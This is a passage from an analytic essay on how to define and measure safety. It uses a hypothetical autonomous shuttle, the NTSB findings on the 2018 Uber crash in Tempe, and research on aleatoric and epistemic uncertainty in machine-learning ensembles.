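The overall miss rate therefore lies between 1.0% and 2.2%. At the upper end, more than half of the injuries happen in fog, though only two of the year's 100 encounters do. The detector's measured loss is the same in every row because the test set contains no fog.

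An analyst who wants a single number might choose one near the middle, say 1.6%. But a different shuttle could also have a miss rate of 1.6%, which its engineers had measured thoroughly in all weather. The operator of the untested shuttle has options that the other operator lacks. She could run trials in fog and perhaps learn that the overall rate is only 1.08%. She could also park the shuttle whenever there is fog, which would leave 0.098 injuries a year from the rest of its operation.

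Adding more shuttles doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Chance variation largely averages out over a fleet of 1,000, but if the shuttles all use the same detector, they all have the same unknown miss rate in fog. The operator can say only that the expected number of injuries is between 100 and 218 a year.

Whether this affects the town's decision depends on its limit. With a ceiling of 0.05 injuries a year, the shuttle fails whatever happens in fog. If the town only requires fewer injuries than the 0.3 a year that human drivers cause, the shuttle passes throughout the range. With a ceiling of 0.2, it passes only if the miss rate in fog is no higher than 51%, and the town doesn't know whether it is. (The range itself is also a judgement. An engineer who has never tested the detector in fog may be wrong about the 60%.)

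### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the engineers still need to assign a probability to every possible miss rate in fog, as a rational person would. If they consider all rates from 1% to 60% equally likely, the average is 30.5%, so the overall miss rate is 1.59% and the expected harm is 0.159 injuries a year. The spread around the average doesn't change the expected harm, because expected injuries rise in direct proportion to misses. If safety is just low expected harm, this shuttle is as safe as one with a thoroughly measured miss rate of 1.59%.

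To illustrate his reply that people can't keep track of so many probabilities, Hansson describes someone who checks a revolver and says she knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at her head and asks to pull the trigger, she can reasonably refuse. In Hansson's view, the higher stakes have moved her from full belief back to uncertainty. But a Bayesian can also explain the refusal by saying that she always gave a bullet a tiny probability, which matters only now that the stakes are higher. The point about human limits also seems too general to help with the fog, because the regulator needs a probability distribution for only one miss rate, which people can manage.

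Möller's 2012 chapter gives a better reply. The probabilities in a risk analysis are usually experts' estimates of how often something really happens, rather than reports of personal confidence, so they can be wrong even if the experts report their beliefs honestly. Suppose that one engineer expects a miss rate of 5% in fog and another expects 50%, and neither has run a test in fog. Both may be consistent Bayesians, but the first calculates 0.108 injuries a year and the second 0.198. A regulator who sees only one of these numbers won't learn that the engineers disagree, or that neither has any evidence from fog.

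Probabilities also help less with outcomes that nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford entry, before airbags were widely introduced around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly. A Bayesian could have reserved some probability for unknown problems, but would have struggled to say how bad they would be or what to do about them.

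Zanotti and colleagues see this difficulty in general-purpose AI, which people can use for tasks that its developers never planned. Developers can predict that someone will trick a code-writing system into producing malware, but it isn't clear how they could estimate the probability of this before a large-scale release. They also can't list every other misuse or say who it would harm. Experience reduces this kind of uncertainty to some extent. For example, engineers made airbags much safer by studying real accidents.

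The Bayesian objection is correct that probabilities can express uncertainty about a hazard people have already identified. A Bayesian can describe the engineers' ignorance of the miss rate in fog with a distribution, and use it to explain why trials would be worth paying for. But expected harm is still an incomplete measure, because a regulator who receives only the average of the distribution can't tell how much is unknown.

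### Is reducing uncertainty a goal of safety or of knowledge?

Suppose the operator runs the trials and finds that the detector misses 40% of people in fog. She now knows almost everything she wanted to know, but the detector hasn't changed, and pedestrians are in as much danger as before. It seems odd to say that the trials made the shuttle safer.

Hansson accepts that, strictly speaking, reducing uncertainty is a goal of knowledge, but he replies that it leads to better practical decisions, for example about how to reduce risk. The operator can use the result to park the shuttle in fog, which protects people. His reply shows that safety work should include finding things out, though it makes knowledge a means to safety rather than a part of it.

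He also says that choosing a less uncertain design keeps the risk within stricter bounds. If the town could buy another detector with a measured miss rate of 1.7% in all weather, it would expect 0.17 injuries a year. That is slightly more than the Bayesian's average of 0.159 for the untested detector, but the untested one could cause as many as 0.218. A cautious town therefore has a good reason to choose the measured detector, but that reason still concerns risk. A defender of the acceptable-risk view could get the same result by requiring that even the highest plausible estimate of the risk be acceptable.

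Möller ties safety more closely to knowledge, since he thinks people can judge safety only from their collective knowledge. On his account, new evidence can change whether the shuttle counts as safe. It seems clearer to say that the trials change whether anyone is justified in calling it safe. The distinction makes little practical difference to a regulator, who can act only on the available evidence.

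Lifeboats also pose a problem for this view because, in one sense, they don't reduce uncertainty: they give no new information about whether the ship will sink. They do reduce the number of people who could die if the analysis is wrong. "Protection against uncertainty" would therefore describe many engineering practices better than "reduction of uncertainty", and it would avoid the objection that safety engineers are merely collecting knowledge.

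### How much risk is a reduction in uncertainty worth?

On this view, the choice is clear when one design has both lower risk and less uncertainty. A detector with a measured miss rate of 0.9% in all weather is safer than the untested one, which misses at least 1.0%. If the measured rate is 2.5%, the town should prefer the untested detector, since it would miss fewer people even at its worst. Between those figures, the town has to decide how many extra expected injuries it would accept in exchange for less uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh ask developers to minimise both risk and uncertainty, but their definition gives no way to weigh one against the other.

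Möller proposed some formal ways to compare safety in his 2006 thesis. In a later thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice*, he argued that neither epistemic uncertainty nor the distribution of a risk can be reduced to a natural measure, roughly one that science could supply without value judgements. His 2012 chapter illustrates the problem of distribution with roadside cables, which save many people in cars but are especially dangerous to motorcyclists. If he is right, more research won't reveal the correct exchange rate, and the town has to choose one.

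None of the replies removes this objection, so it does limit the view. But it is a weak reason to prefer expected harm, which also has to weigh broken legs against deaths. The objection is also a reason not to assume that every precaution improves safety. *Is it safe?*, a thesis on safety factors by Clausen, discusses countervailing risks, where protection against one danger increases another. If the operator parks the shuttle in fog, some of its passengers will drive through the same fog in their own cars, and the town may know just as little about how many people they will hit.

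## The view that only whole systems are safe or unsafe

Leveson's systems view treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts work together in a particular setting. On this view, a detector has a miss rate and a brake has a stopping force, but only the hypothetical shuttle on its route, together with its operator, its rules and the people around it, can be safe or unsafe. If fog keeps the shuttle parked, the town's safety depends partly on how its passengers travel instead, which nobody could learn by studying the detector.

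### Accidents in which nothing fails

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be safe.

Suppose the team that built the shuttle's detector promises an answer within half a second and delivers it, but the team that designed the brakes assumed a tenth of a second. At 8 metres per second, the shuttle travels 3.2 metres further than the brake designers planned for before it starts to brake, which may be enough to hit someone. Each part works as its designers promised, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong. Leveson told Control, a trade magazine, that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". She blamed the growing complexity of the connections between components, which software makes worse.

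Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events that leads back to a root cause. According to Dobbe, Leveson objects that such chains tend to pick out a technical fault or an operator's mistake and leave out the conditions that made it likely. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that a good accident model should go beyond blame and help engineers learn about every factor involved, including social and organisational ones.

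### Accidents as inadequate control

Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Designers begin with a hazard and turn it into a constraint, such as "the shuttle must never be closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance". Something then has to enforce the constraint. This controller may be a computer or a person, and Dobbe lists four conditions that it has to meet:

1. **Goal.** It has objectives and safety constraints to enforce. The shuttle's computer has to keep to the timetable without breaking the distance constraint.
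2. **Action.** It can change the state of the system, in this case by braking.
3. **Observability.** It can find out the state of the system, here from camera images.
4. **Model.** It contains a model of what it controls, such as where people are, where they are going and how quickly the shuttle can stop.

These conditions form a loop. The camera supplies feedback, the computer updates its model and chooses an action, the brakes change the shuttle's speed, and the next image shows the result. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the real situation. If a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb but the model still places her on the pavement, carrying on would be sensible if the model were correct.

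A mismatch can lead to four kinds of control error. The shuttle may do something unsafe, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, or fail to brake at all. It may also brake too late, or release the brakes before she has cleared the road.

The shuttle's computer is the lowest controller. An operator supervises it, a company supervises the operator, and a regulator supervises the company. Each needs feedback and a reasonably accurate model of the level below. They can enforce constraints through physical design, rules, or a culture in which employees report problems.

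Dobbe also applies the model to a case with no moving machines, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards among its goals. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but it would still have had no way to take into account the harm to those it did accuse.

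### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, take their division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the study of natural disasters. For a volcano, these are the eruption, the people living nearby and their lack of shelters or evacuation plans. There is no risk unless all three are present. (Hazard here means the source of harm and how likely it is to strike, which is broader than Leveson's dangerous state.)

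The hypothetical shuttle shows how much the last two matter. Suppose the operator uses the same model of shuttle, with the same detector, to move equipment around a fenced depot. Only two people a year get in its way, and they are trained staff who nearly always step clear.

| | Fenced depot | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: people in the path each year | 2 | 100 |
| Hazard: share of them whom the detector misses | 1% | 1% |
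| Vulnerability: share of misses that cause a serious injury | 1% | 10% |
| Expected serious injuries a year | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The street is 500 times as dangerous, because it has 50 times the exposure and 10 times the vulnerability. In the depot, even a detector that missed half of all people would cause only 0.01 injuries a year. To match that on the street, a detector could miss no more than one person in 1,000.

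The breakdown also points to different remedies. Improving the detector reduces the hazard, but a fence reduces exposure and training people reduces vulnerability. Zanotti and colleagues cite social robots for older people or for children with autism. These robots rarely injure anyone and each reaches few people, so the main concern is how vulnerable those people are.

All of this is compatible with the acceptable-risk view. Zanotti and colleagues say that they are analysing risk, not redefining it, and a defender of acceptable risk would also accept the shuttle more readily in the depot than on the street. The systems view adds that the parts of a risk calculation can affect one another.

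For example, suppose that engineers halve the street shuttle's miss rate to 0.5%. Pedestrians notice how reliably it stops, so 150 of them a year now step in front of it instead of 100. They also pay less attention to it, so 15% of misses cause a serious injury. The expected number of injuries is then

150 × 0.005 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11 a year

which is slightly more than before, although the detector is twice as good. An analyst who foresaw these reactions could include them in an ordinary risk calculation. However, someone who had given the detector a target and checked only whether it met the target would have reported an improvement. The National Academies call it a major part of verification to determine whether the combined components are safe.

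### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one employee at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman as the car approached.

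| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
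| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had therefore detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from what objects of that type usually do, and a bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along the lane. The designers also hadn't made crossing the road a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian.

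The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. The company had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

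The delay alone doesn't explain her death. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked without delay and as hard as the software allowed, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the higher limit the company adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

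That left the employee at the wheel, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse when it rarely fails.

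About five months before the crash, the company reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

### Missing data or missing control?

One explanation of the crash is that the software was trained on too few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads. This would be a case of the thin coverage that Varshney warned about, and it may explain the changing labels, though the NTSB didn't discuss the training examples in its findings. A correct and stable label might have been enough to save the woman, because the software could then have predicted her path from her speed.

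The control explanation starts from the constraint that the car must not drive into anything moving into its path, whatever it is. The software had feedback about the woman, but it kept deleting the part of its model that showed her crossing. The operator had a clear view of the road but wasn't looking at it. The company had recordings of its operators but seldom watched the recordings, and its plan for emergencies assumed that the operators were paying attention. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them to expect it.

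The two explanations lead to different repairs. More examples would help with the next person who pushes a bicycle across a road, but perhaps not with the next object that the software can't classify. After the crash, the company addressed both problems. In the company's own simulation, the newer software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The company also made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and put a second operator back in the car. These other changes would help even when the software gets the label wrong, so the control explanation is more useful here.

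The systems view is also easier to defend after an accident. Once investigators know what happened, they can nearly always find a constraint that somebody should have enforced. The test is whether the view would have identified that constraint beforehand. In Tempe it probably would have, because the company already knew that people crossed there and that its operators used their phones.

### Safety as the ability to succeed

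The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has proposed defining safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Traditionally, a system is considered safe if as few things as possible go wrong. Hollnagel argues that people keep complex systems working by constantly adjusting to circumstances, and that safety researchers should study this everyday work as well as the rare accidents.

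Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Counting accidents on those trips would have revealed little, but studying why the trips went well would have shown that human operators had to be ready for people crossing where the software didn't expect them. That would have been a reason to keep the second operator. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber instead removed the second operator partly because everything was going so well.

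The example also shows how Hollnagel's definition could easily mislead. A long run of successes doesn't show that a system can succeed under varying conditions, because the conditions may not have varied much. The definition also blurs the line between safety and performance, since a shuttle that never leaves the depot succeeds at nothing, yet it would be odd to call it dangerous. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) proposes an alternative in which safety still depends on controlling the behaviour that emerges from interactions.

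### Who is responsible?

A theory that attributes an accident to the classifier, the operator, the managers and the state government seems to make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the people and institutions involved can blame one another. For example, the company can say that the operator broke its rules, and she can say that nobody enforced them.

Dobbe answers that designers should assign each constraint, before any accident, to someone who can enforce it. They should draw the system's boundary widely enough to include the conditions they have some control over, and leave the rest to institutions with the power to act. Narrower explanations can also misplace responsibility. Dobbe cites research on how organisations blame frontline operators for failures that the operators could hardly have prevented, and warns that a legal requirement for human oversight can make this worse.

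The NTSB's report shows that an account of the whole system can still be specific. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. It made specific recommendations to four named bodies. For example, it asked Arizona to require companies that want to test such vehicles to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

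This already answers the objection about responsibility, but only partly answers it about blame. When both the operator and the company failed to enforce a constraint, the control model has no rule for dividing the blame between them. Courts have to divide it on other grounds, such as what each party knew and could reasonably have done.

### Safety without a number

The town also has to decide whether to license the shuttle, and a diagram of control loops doesn't show how many people will be hurt. Leveson suggests that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate safety. Dobbe adds that a single probability can combine many dangerous situations that no one has described, as can the single score that developers use to train a model.

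A list of constraints has the opposite weakness. No shuttle can always stay at least its stopping distance from pedestrians, because a child may run out from behind a parked van. The town then has to ask how often the shuttle may break the constraint, which is a question about probability.

One possible reply is to count violations, meaning the times the shuttle comes too close to someone. If this happens 20 times a year, the operator can detect a change within months, whereas one injury every ten years gives almost no information. The town would still need to estimate how many violations end in injury, but the count would reflect the detector, the brakes, the speed and the pedestrians together.

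Supporters also say the method finds dangers that other methods overlook. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on Leveson's approach, claims that controlled studies show the approach finds more of the ways an accident could happen. This is some evidence in its favour, but a longer list of dangers doesn't necessarily lead to fewer accidents. Someone still has to decide which dangers deserve money and attention, and expected harm is useful for that.

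High scores for components also don't show that the whole system is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons about responsible AI from sociotechnical disasters. The AUC in its title is a common measure of how well a classifier separates two kinds of case. The hypothetical detector could have a perfect AUC and still produce its output too late for the brakes to work.

### Models built before their uses are known

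The systems view is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A developer may train one model that other companies later build into medical, financial and educational products. If only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, the developer seems unable to say anything about the model's safety before release, when the model is easiest to change.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues for system safety in response to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI. Their descriptions of the approach have much in common, and the International Report's definition includes the interactions between hardware, software, organisations and people. The approach is difficult to apply because a developer can't examine how a model interacts with an organisation that hasn't yet decided to use it.

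Zanotti and colleagues suggest working on each component of risk separately. Developers or regulators can reduce hazards by keeping language models out of some uses, such as medical diagnosis, even if they can't predict every error. They can reduce exposure by releasing a model to a few users first, and they can give priority to protecting the most vulnerable people. But Zanotti and colleagues admit that a small trial may not reveal dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, while a larger trial puts more people at risk. They therefore want monitoring to continue after release.

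Developers also control more of the system than the objection implies. A company that runs a model on its own computers decides who gets an account, which requests to block and how staff respond to misuse, and it can analyse these controls before release. If it lets people download the model instead, it gives up most of this control and can analyse much less of the system beforehand.

A less strict version of the view would allow some judgements about components. Chemists call an explosive unsafe if it detonates at a light touch, although someone could store it harmlessly in a remote bunker. They mean that it would be dangerous in almost any setting where people are likely to use it. Similarly, a developer can call a model unsafe if it readily gives weapon-building help to anyone who asks. The shuttle's detector cannot be judged in this general way, because its danger varies 500-fold between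 the depot and the street.

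## Can the uncertainty of a learned component be measured?

Even if the danger of the hypothetical shuttle depends on the whole system, a reliable measure of uncertainty for each of its detector's predictions could let the shuttle slow down when the detector is unsure. The 1% miss rate doesn't allow this, because it is an average and doesn't show which images the detector is likely to get wrong. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue that uncertainty about individual cases matters more in practice than the average accuracy that researchers often report.

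The detector already returns a number for each image, but an output of 0.5 can have different causes. The image may be so blurred that no detector could do better, or it may show something that the training images never included. A better camera would help with the blurred image, and more training examples would help with the unfamiliar one. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by splitting a prediction's uncertainty into parts, but critics doubt that the usual split succeeds.

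### Where uncertainty enters

Some uncertainty arises before any data are collected. The town wants a shuttle that doesn't hurt people, and the developers have to turn that wish into a task with categories such as "person" and "clear path". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) discusses the "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The gap widens when the surroundings are complicated and when a machine takes over decisions from a person who understood the context. An image contains only pixel values, so someone has to decide whether "person" includes a child on a scooter or a face on a poster.

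The developers then collect images in particular places and seasons, using a camera with a limited resolution and field of view. Annotators label the images and sometimes make mistakes or disagree. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) discusses label noise, measurement error and omitted variables (facts that would help the prediction but that nobody recorded). For the shuttle, an omitted variable could be the distance to each point in the image, which would distinguish a person from a poster.

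Next, the developers choose a model class, the set of functions that training can select from. If the class is too simple, even its best member will make avoidable mistakes. Training also starts from random values, so the same images can produce different detectors. Finally, the shuttle may meet conditions that the training images don't represent, which is called distribution shift.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

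Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that people attribute to chance or noise in the process they are predicting. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Noisy labels usually count as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and a shortage of examples as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

Textbook accounts add that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. However, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that theory guarantees this reduction only if the data are infinite and cover all the relevant inputs, and the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose roll is random only for people who don't track its exact motion. (The paper makes an exception for fundamental physics, where some randomness may be part of the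 theory itself.) Similarly, a dark shape at dusk may be impossible to identify from the shuttle's camera images but easy to identify with a heat sensor.

Experts disagree about whether the error caused by an overly simple model class is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the dispute with a straight line fitted to curved data. More data won't make a straight line fit the curve, so some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because the analyst could fit a curve instead. A developer who considers the error aleatoric may stop looking for a better model.

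Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and models in use are the right ones. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that this kind never shows up as a wider error bar, because analysts calculate error bars within the model they have chosen. Before 2008, for example, financial models didn't give a wide range for the chance that mortgages in different regions would fail together. They left that scenario out. (Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the essay's prose, but stands by its argument.)

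The shuttle could have the same problem with a fallen tree. Its detector correctly reports, with almost no uncertainty, that no person is in the path. The shuttle keeps going and hits the tree, injuring its passengers, because the developers did not include trees among the reasons to stop.

### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

The most widely used measures start from entropy. If p is the predicted probability that a person is in the path, the entropy of the prediction in bits is

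H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a binary prediction that gives one outcome probability p is 1 bit when p is 0.5, as for a fair coin toss, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. When p is 0.9 or 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

To find out how much of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, developers need more than one plausible model. They often train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting values. In the benchmark in *probly* (2026), each ensemble averages the predictions of ten models.

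Let Y be the unknown label and M the unknown correct model, with each member equally likely to be correct. The combined uncertainty about Y and M is the same whichever of them someone learns first:

H(M) + H(Y | M) = H(Y) + H(M | Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so H(Y | M) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the correct model. Rearranging gives

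H(Y) = H(Y | M) + [H(M) − H(M | Y)]

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The term in brackets is the mutual information between label and model, or how much knowing the label would help identify the correct model. It measures disagreement among the members, and researchers usually read it as epistemic uncertainty.

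The table applies this to three ensembles of two members. All three have an average prediction of 0.5.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.53 bit |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

We can check the first row with the term in brackets. Before the label is known, the two members are equally likely to be correct, so the uncertainty about the model is 1 bit. If there turns out to be a person, the member that predicted 0.9 becomes 90% likely to be correct. Learning the label has then reduced the uncertainty about the model by 0.53 bit, to 0.47 bit. In the second row the members agree, so they remain equally likely to be correct whatever the label is.

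*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes, from earlier work, that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the formula gives only 0.28 bit of disagreement, about half as much as for an ensemble that has narrowed the choice to 0.9 or 0.1. Researchers also dispute how much epistemic uncertainty there is in the third row. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, those who equate it with disagreement consider it as high as possible, while those who count the remaining plausible models consider it close to zero. A third group judges it by how far the image is from the training images, which the table doesn't give.

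### One label for several quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover everything researchers want to measure. It finds that "aleatoric" can refer to the uncertainty that would remain after the model had learned from infinite data, but that researchers have also used it for the variability of the training data, the variability of the evaluation data, and the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions.

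The epistemic uncertainty computed from an ensemble can differ greatly from the uncertainty that more data would remove. For example, if a detector has learned almost nothing, every member of the ensemble may return a probability of 0.5 for a person in plain view. The decomposition then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although training on a few hundred more images might remove nearly all of that bit.

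"Epistemic" has similar problems. It can mean how much a prediction's entropy would fall after infinite data, the uncertainty about the model's parameters, or the mutual information. Uncertainty about the parameters may not matter for predictions, since different parameters can produce the same detector. Mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on very simple models that were certain to converge to the truth eventually. Even there, the estimate could be far off when the models had been trained on few examples, though it improved with more examples.

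Mutual information is still useful for choosing which examples to label next. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it worked better for this purpose than total entropy, even though it was a worse estimate of the long-run improvement. They suggest that it tracks what the model will learn from the next example, which matters more when developers can label only a few examples.

Their alternative starts from a decision and the losses it could lead to. It defines the uncertainty of a prediction as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the prediction itself. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is logarithmic loss, which penalises a prediction more the less probable it made the true label.

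Suppose instead that the shuttle's developers set a penalty of 100 for driving on when a person is in the path and a penalty of 1 for stopping needlessly. If the probability of a person is p, the expected penalty is 100p for driving on and 1 − p for stopping. At p = 0.5, stopping is clearly better, with an expected penalty of 0.5 compared with 50 for driving on. At p = 0.01, stopping is only slightly better, with an expected penalty of 0.99 compared with 1. The best action therefore has a higher expected penalty at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, even though the entropy of the prediction is lower, at 0.08 bit compared with 1 bit.

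The same penalties show when disagreement is worth resolving:

| Members' predictions | Disagreement | Expected penalty now | Expected penalty if the correct member were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 and 0 | 0.01 bit | 0.99 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the shuttle should stop whichever member is correct, so finding out which one it is doesn't help. In the second row, the members barely disagree in bits, but half the expected penalty depends on which of them is correct. An engineer who ranked images by disagreement in bits would investigate the wrong one. (The penalties are invented, and a different pair would give different results.)

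Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, but the division depends on the loss, how the model learns and how people gather new data. They warn that all of these calculations use the model's own beliefs. A badly wrong model can be very certain, so they insist on checking the model against outside evidence.

### Uncertainty that more training data can't remove

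*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its standard definition. The argument centers on how people gather data.

Young's construction has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. For input 0, each label is a new coin toss, independent of the hidden one. For input 1, the label always equals the hidden result. The task is to predict the label for input 1, but every training example has input 0.

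The prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knew the hidden coin's result would also know the label, so all of this uncertainty is mutual information, which the standard measure counts as epistemic. A single example with input 1 would remove the uncertainty, but even ten million examples with input 0 would leave it at 1 bit. If epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data would remove, as in the standard definition, then this uncertainty isn't epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because no chance remains once the coin's result is known.

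Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty where the usual account has two. The shuttle could have all of them:

| Kind | What would reduce it | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, given the present sensors and model | A blurred shape at dusk |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | Cyclists, who appear in only a few of the summer images |
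| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Fog, if clear-weather images reveal nothing about it |

This division is more useful to developers than a single epistemic number because it shows whether they need more images or different ones. For example, the shuttle's developers would waste money if they responded to uncertainty about fog by taking another million photographs in July.

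Real training data seldom exclude a condition completely, and Young shows that even a few relevant examples eventually help, though this can require a large training set. Suppose that labels for input 1 match the hidden coin 90% of the time and that one training example in 100,000 has input 1. Among 78,000 examples, the developers would expect fewer than one with input 1, and Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains on average.

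New data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model has to predict the second of two hidden coin flips and treats the first as the unknown fact about the world. Knowing the first flip wouldn't help predict the second, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about the second counts as aleatoric. If a sensor then reports whether the two flips match, knowing the first would determine the second, so the same 1 bit counts as epistemic, although the prediction is no better than before.

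Someone could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because it makes reducibility depend on which data people can collect. Researchers also still use the stricter meaning in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source, and some papers validate a measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows. Young's reply seems fair. It shows that a claim about reducibility is incomplete until someone has named the data, but not that the distinction is useless.

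### Why members of an ensemble can agree and be ignorant

Young's construction also creates a problem for ensembles. Suppose again that the label for input 1 matches the hidden coin 90% of the time. An ensemble that represented this faithfully would have half its members return 0.9 and half return 0.1, a disagreement of 0.53 bits.

Suppose that developers train every member of the ensemble on many such problems, each with its own hidden coin. Across those problems, half of the labels for input 1 are 1, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.5. With enough training, all the members predict 0.5 and no longer disagree. The ensemble's predictions then match the second row of the entropy table instead of the first, although the true mutual information is still 0.53 bit. In Young's experiments with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bit early in training to 0.0005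 bit when training lasted 3,000 times as long.

Checking the model's calibration wouldn't reveal this. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, people should be present in 30% of the images for which it returns 0.3. A model that returns 0.5 for input 1 is calibrated across many such problems, because the predicted outcome occurs in half of them.

The members of an ensemble can also disagree too much. When a model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, many settings fit the examples perfectly, and the random starting values help determine which one training finds. For linear models, Young proves that the variance among members' predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of those starting values. Doubling the scale therefore quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, although the developer has learned nothing about the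 road. In simulations with 60 adjustable numbers, 20 examples and 256 members, Young's formula for this variance had a median error of 1.9%.

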